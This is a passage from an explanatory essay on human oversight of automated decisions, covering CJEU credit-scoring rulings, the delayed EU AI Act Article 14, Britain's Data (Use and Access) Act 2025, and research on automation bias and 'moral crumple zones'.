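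It also matters which applicants a court counts. Suppose Bank B receives another 900 applications from people with high scores and turns down 300 of them for other reasons. Its decisions match the score in 695 of 1,000 cases, which looks like moderate reliance. For people with low scores, the match is still 95%. The CJEU's reasoning concerned refusals, so the 95% figure is probably the relevant one, but a lender could argue for the overall figure.

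Another difficulty is that the agency's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. If SCHUFA sold the same score to both banks, it might be making automated decisions about Bank B's applicants but not Bank A's. It may not know how either bank uses the score.

In February 2025, Rijo reports, the CJEU ruled that companies that make automated decisions must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An income threshold that a loan officer made up on the spot would clearly not meet this requirement. Companies that claim a trade secret can't simply refuse to answer and must submit it to a regulator or court. Three months after the ruling, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an adequate explanation.

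Regulators have also begun to impose large penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, mainly over software that suspended drivers or closed their accounts between 2020 and 2022 (EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber said that it would appeal, that it had ended these practices years ago, and that its current policies include human reviews, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Whether such reviews are enough depends on whether the reviewers ever overrule the software for a good reason.

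### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely too much on that output.

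Article 14 does not yet bind anyone who makes or uses such software. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. It also weakens employers' duty to train staff, from ensuring that they understand AI well enough to taking measures to support their understanding.

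Making people aware of automation bias is a modest goal. Explaining the errors it causes only partly helped Skitka's students, and awareness doesn't help staff who must meet a target for how often they agree with the software.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If a bank clerk signs whatever a credit score suggests, the clerk's involvement probably wouldn't count as meaningful. But the Act lets ministers declare that human involvement is or isn't meaningful in particular kinds of case, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser.

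The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did. This test depends on formal authority, while the general test comes closer to depending on effective authority.

An organisation that fails the British test of meaningful human involvement now faces lighter restrictions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from banning automated decisions with exceptions to allowing them with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, a British lender has generally been free to let software decide, as long as it tells applicants and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive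 information such as health data. A lender therefore has less reason to pay someone to sign refusals for show, although it still avoids the safeguards if it can present that person's involvement as meaningful.

What "meaningful" requires is still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance in the spring, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

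### Two arguments against relying on a human overseer

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. He argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed or contested algorithms without having to defend them.

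The first step fits much of the evidence from courts and hospitals, including the bail judges who mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The second step is harder to test because we would need to know whether a government would have dropped an algorithm if it couldn't promise a human check. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then have to approve both.

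In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person overseeing a failed machine to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it, because the human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

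The conditions for this exist in lending. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer credit, notes that one purpose of putting people into automated systems is to assign accountability and liability. The experienced officers at the German bank even took on that accountability voluntarily by giving customers their own reasons for the software's refusals.

But people do not always blame the nearest person. The bank's newer officers blamed CleverLoan, and one said that "you can't actually make mistakes". Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less for missing a brain bleed when the AI had missed it too than when the AI had caught it.

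How people describe the AI may also matter. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, some of whom read about an AI described as an employee. This description lowered the accountability they assigned to individuals by nine percentage points and raised the AI's by eight. These managers also found 18% fewer errors. Calling AI a tool may therefore help if it reminds people that checking the work is still their job.

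### Conditions under which oversight can work

Green's evidence may show only that organisations set up oversight badly. CleverLoan's users could not overrule it. Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica's figures are right, had 1.2 seconds per claim. Reviewers with time, information and the power to disagree might do much better. Not every lender works like the German bank. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that several people usually take part in a bank's lending decisions and often intervene in the automated process as well as monitoring it.

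Some evidence supports each condition. A time limit made volunteers in the puzzle experiments worse at correcting wrong advice, and the bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had information it lacked.

Mayer and colleagues' third case shows how people can learn about the AI itself. At a plant-breeding company, AI took over the sorting of seeds from specialists who had done it by eye and hand. At first the specialists masked their ignorance, telling colleagues that the AI had rejected seeds for their colour when they didn't know the reason. Those colleagues complained, because they needed details to decide which country to send each batch to. The specialists then studied the AI's images, compared them with how the seeds grew and began holding weekly meetings about them. Eventually they could explain the sorting, although they still couldn't reverse it. Loan officers would find this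 harder, since they usually see a customer only once and get no such feedback on refusals.

Holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions may also help. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that participants showed less automation bias when researchers did this, but Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tested the same approach on professional pilots. Still, staff have more reason to check the software's recommendations if they are judged on accuracy than if they are judged on how often they agree with it.

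*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) studied the power to overrule AI at a large European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Although the banker could override good recommendations, her involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers were also more likely to follow advice she had been involved in.

Supporters of oversight can take this as a success, since customers took more notice of sound advice. But it also shows why Green worries, because the banker's presence made the advice more persuasive even though its quality stayed the same. If the AI's advice had been bad and she had failed to notice, the same effect would have led more customers into poor investments.

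Green's proposal allows oversight if someone first proves that it works. A lender could test its reviewers by adding applications with deliberately wrong scores to their queue, along with some correctly scored ones, and counting how often they overrule each kind.
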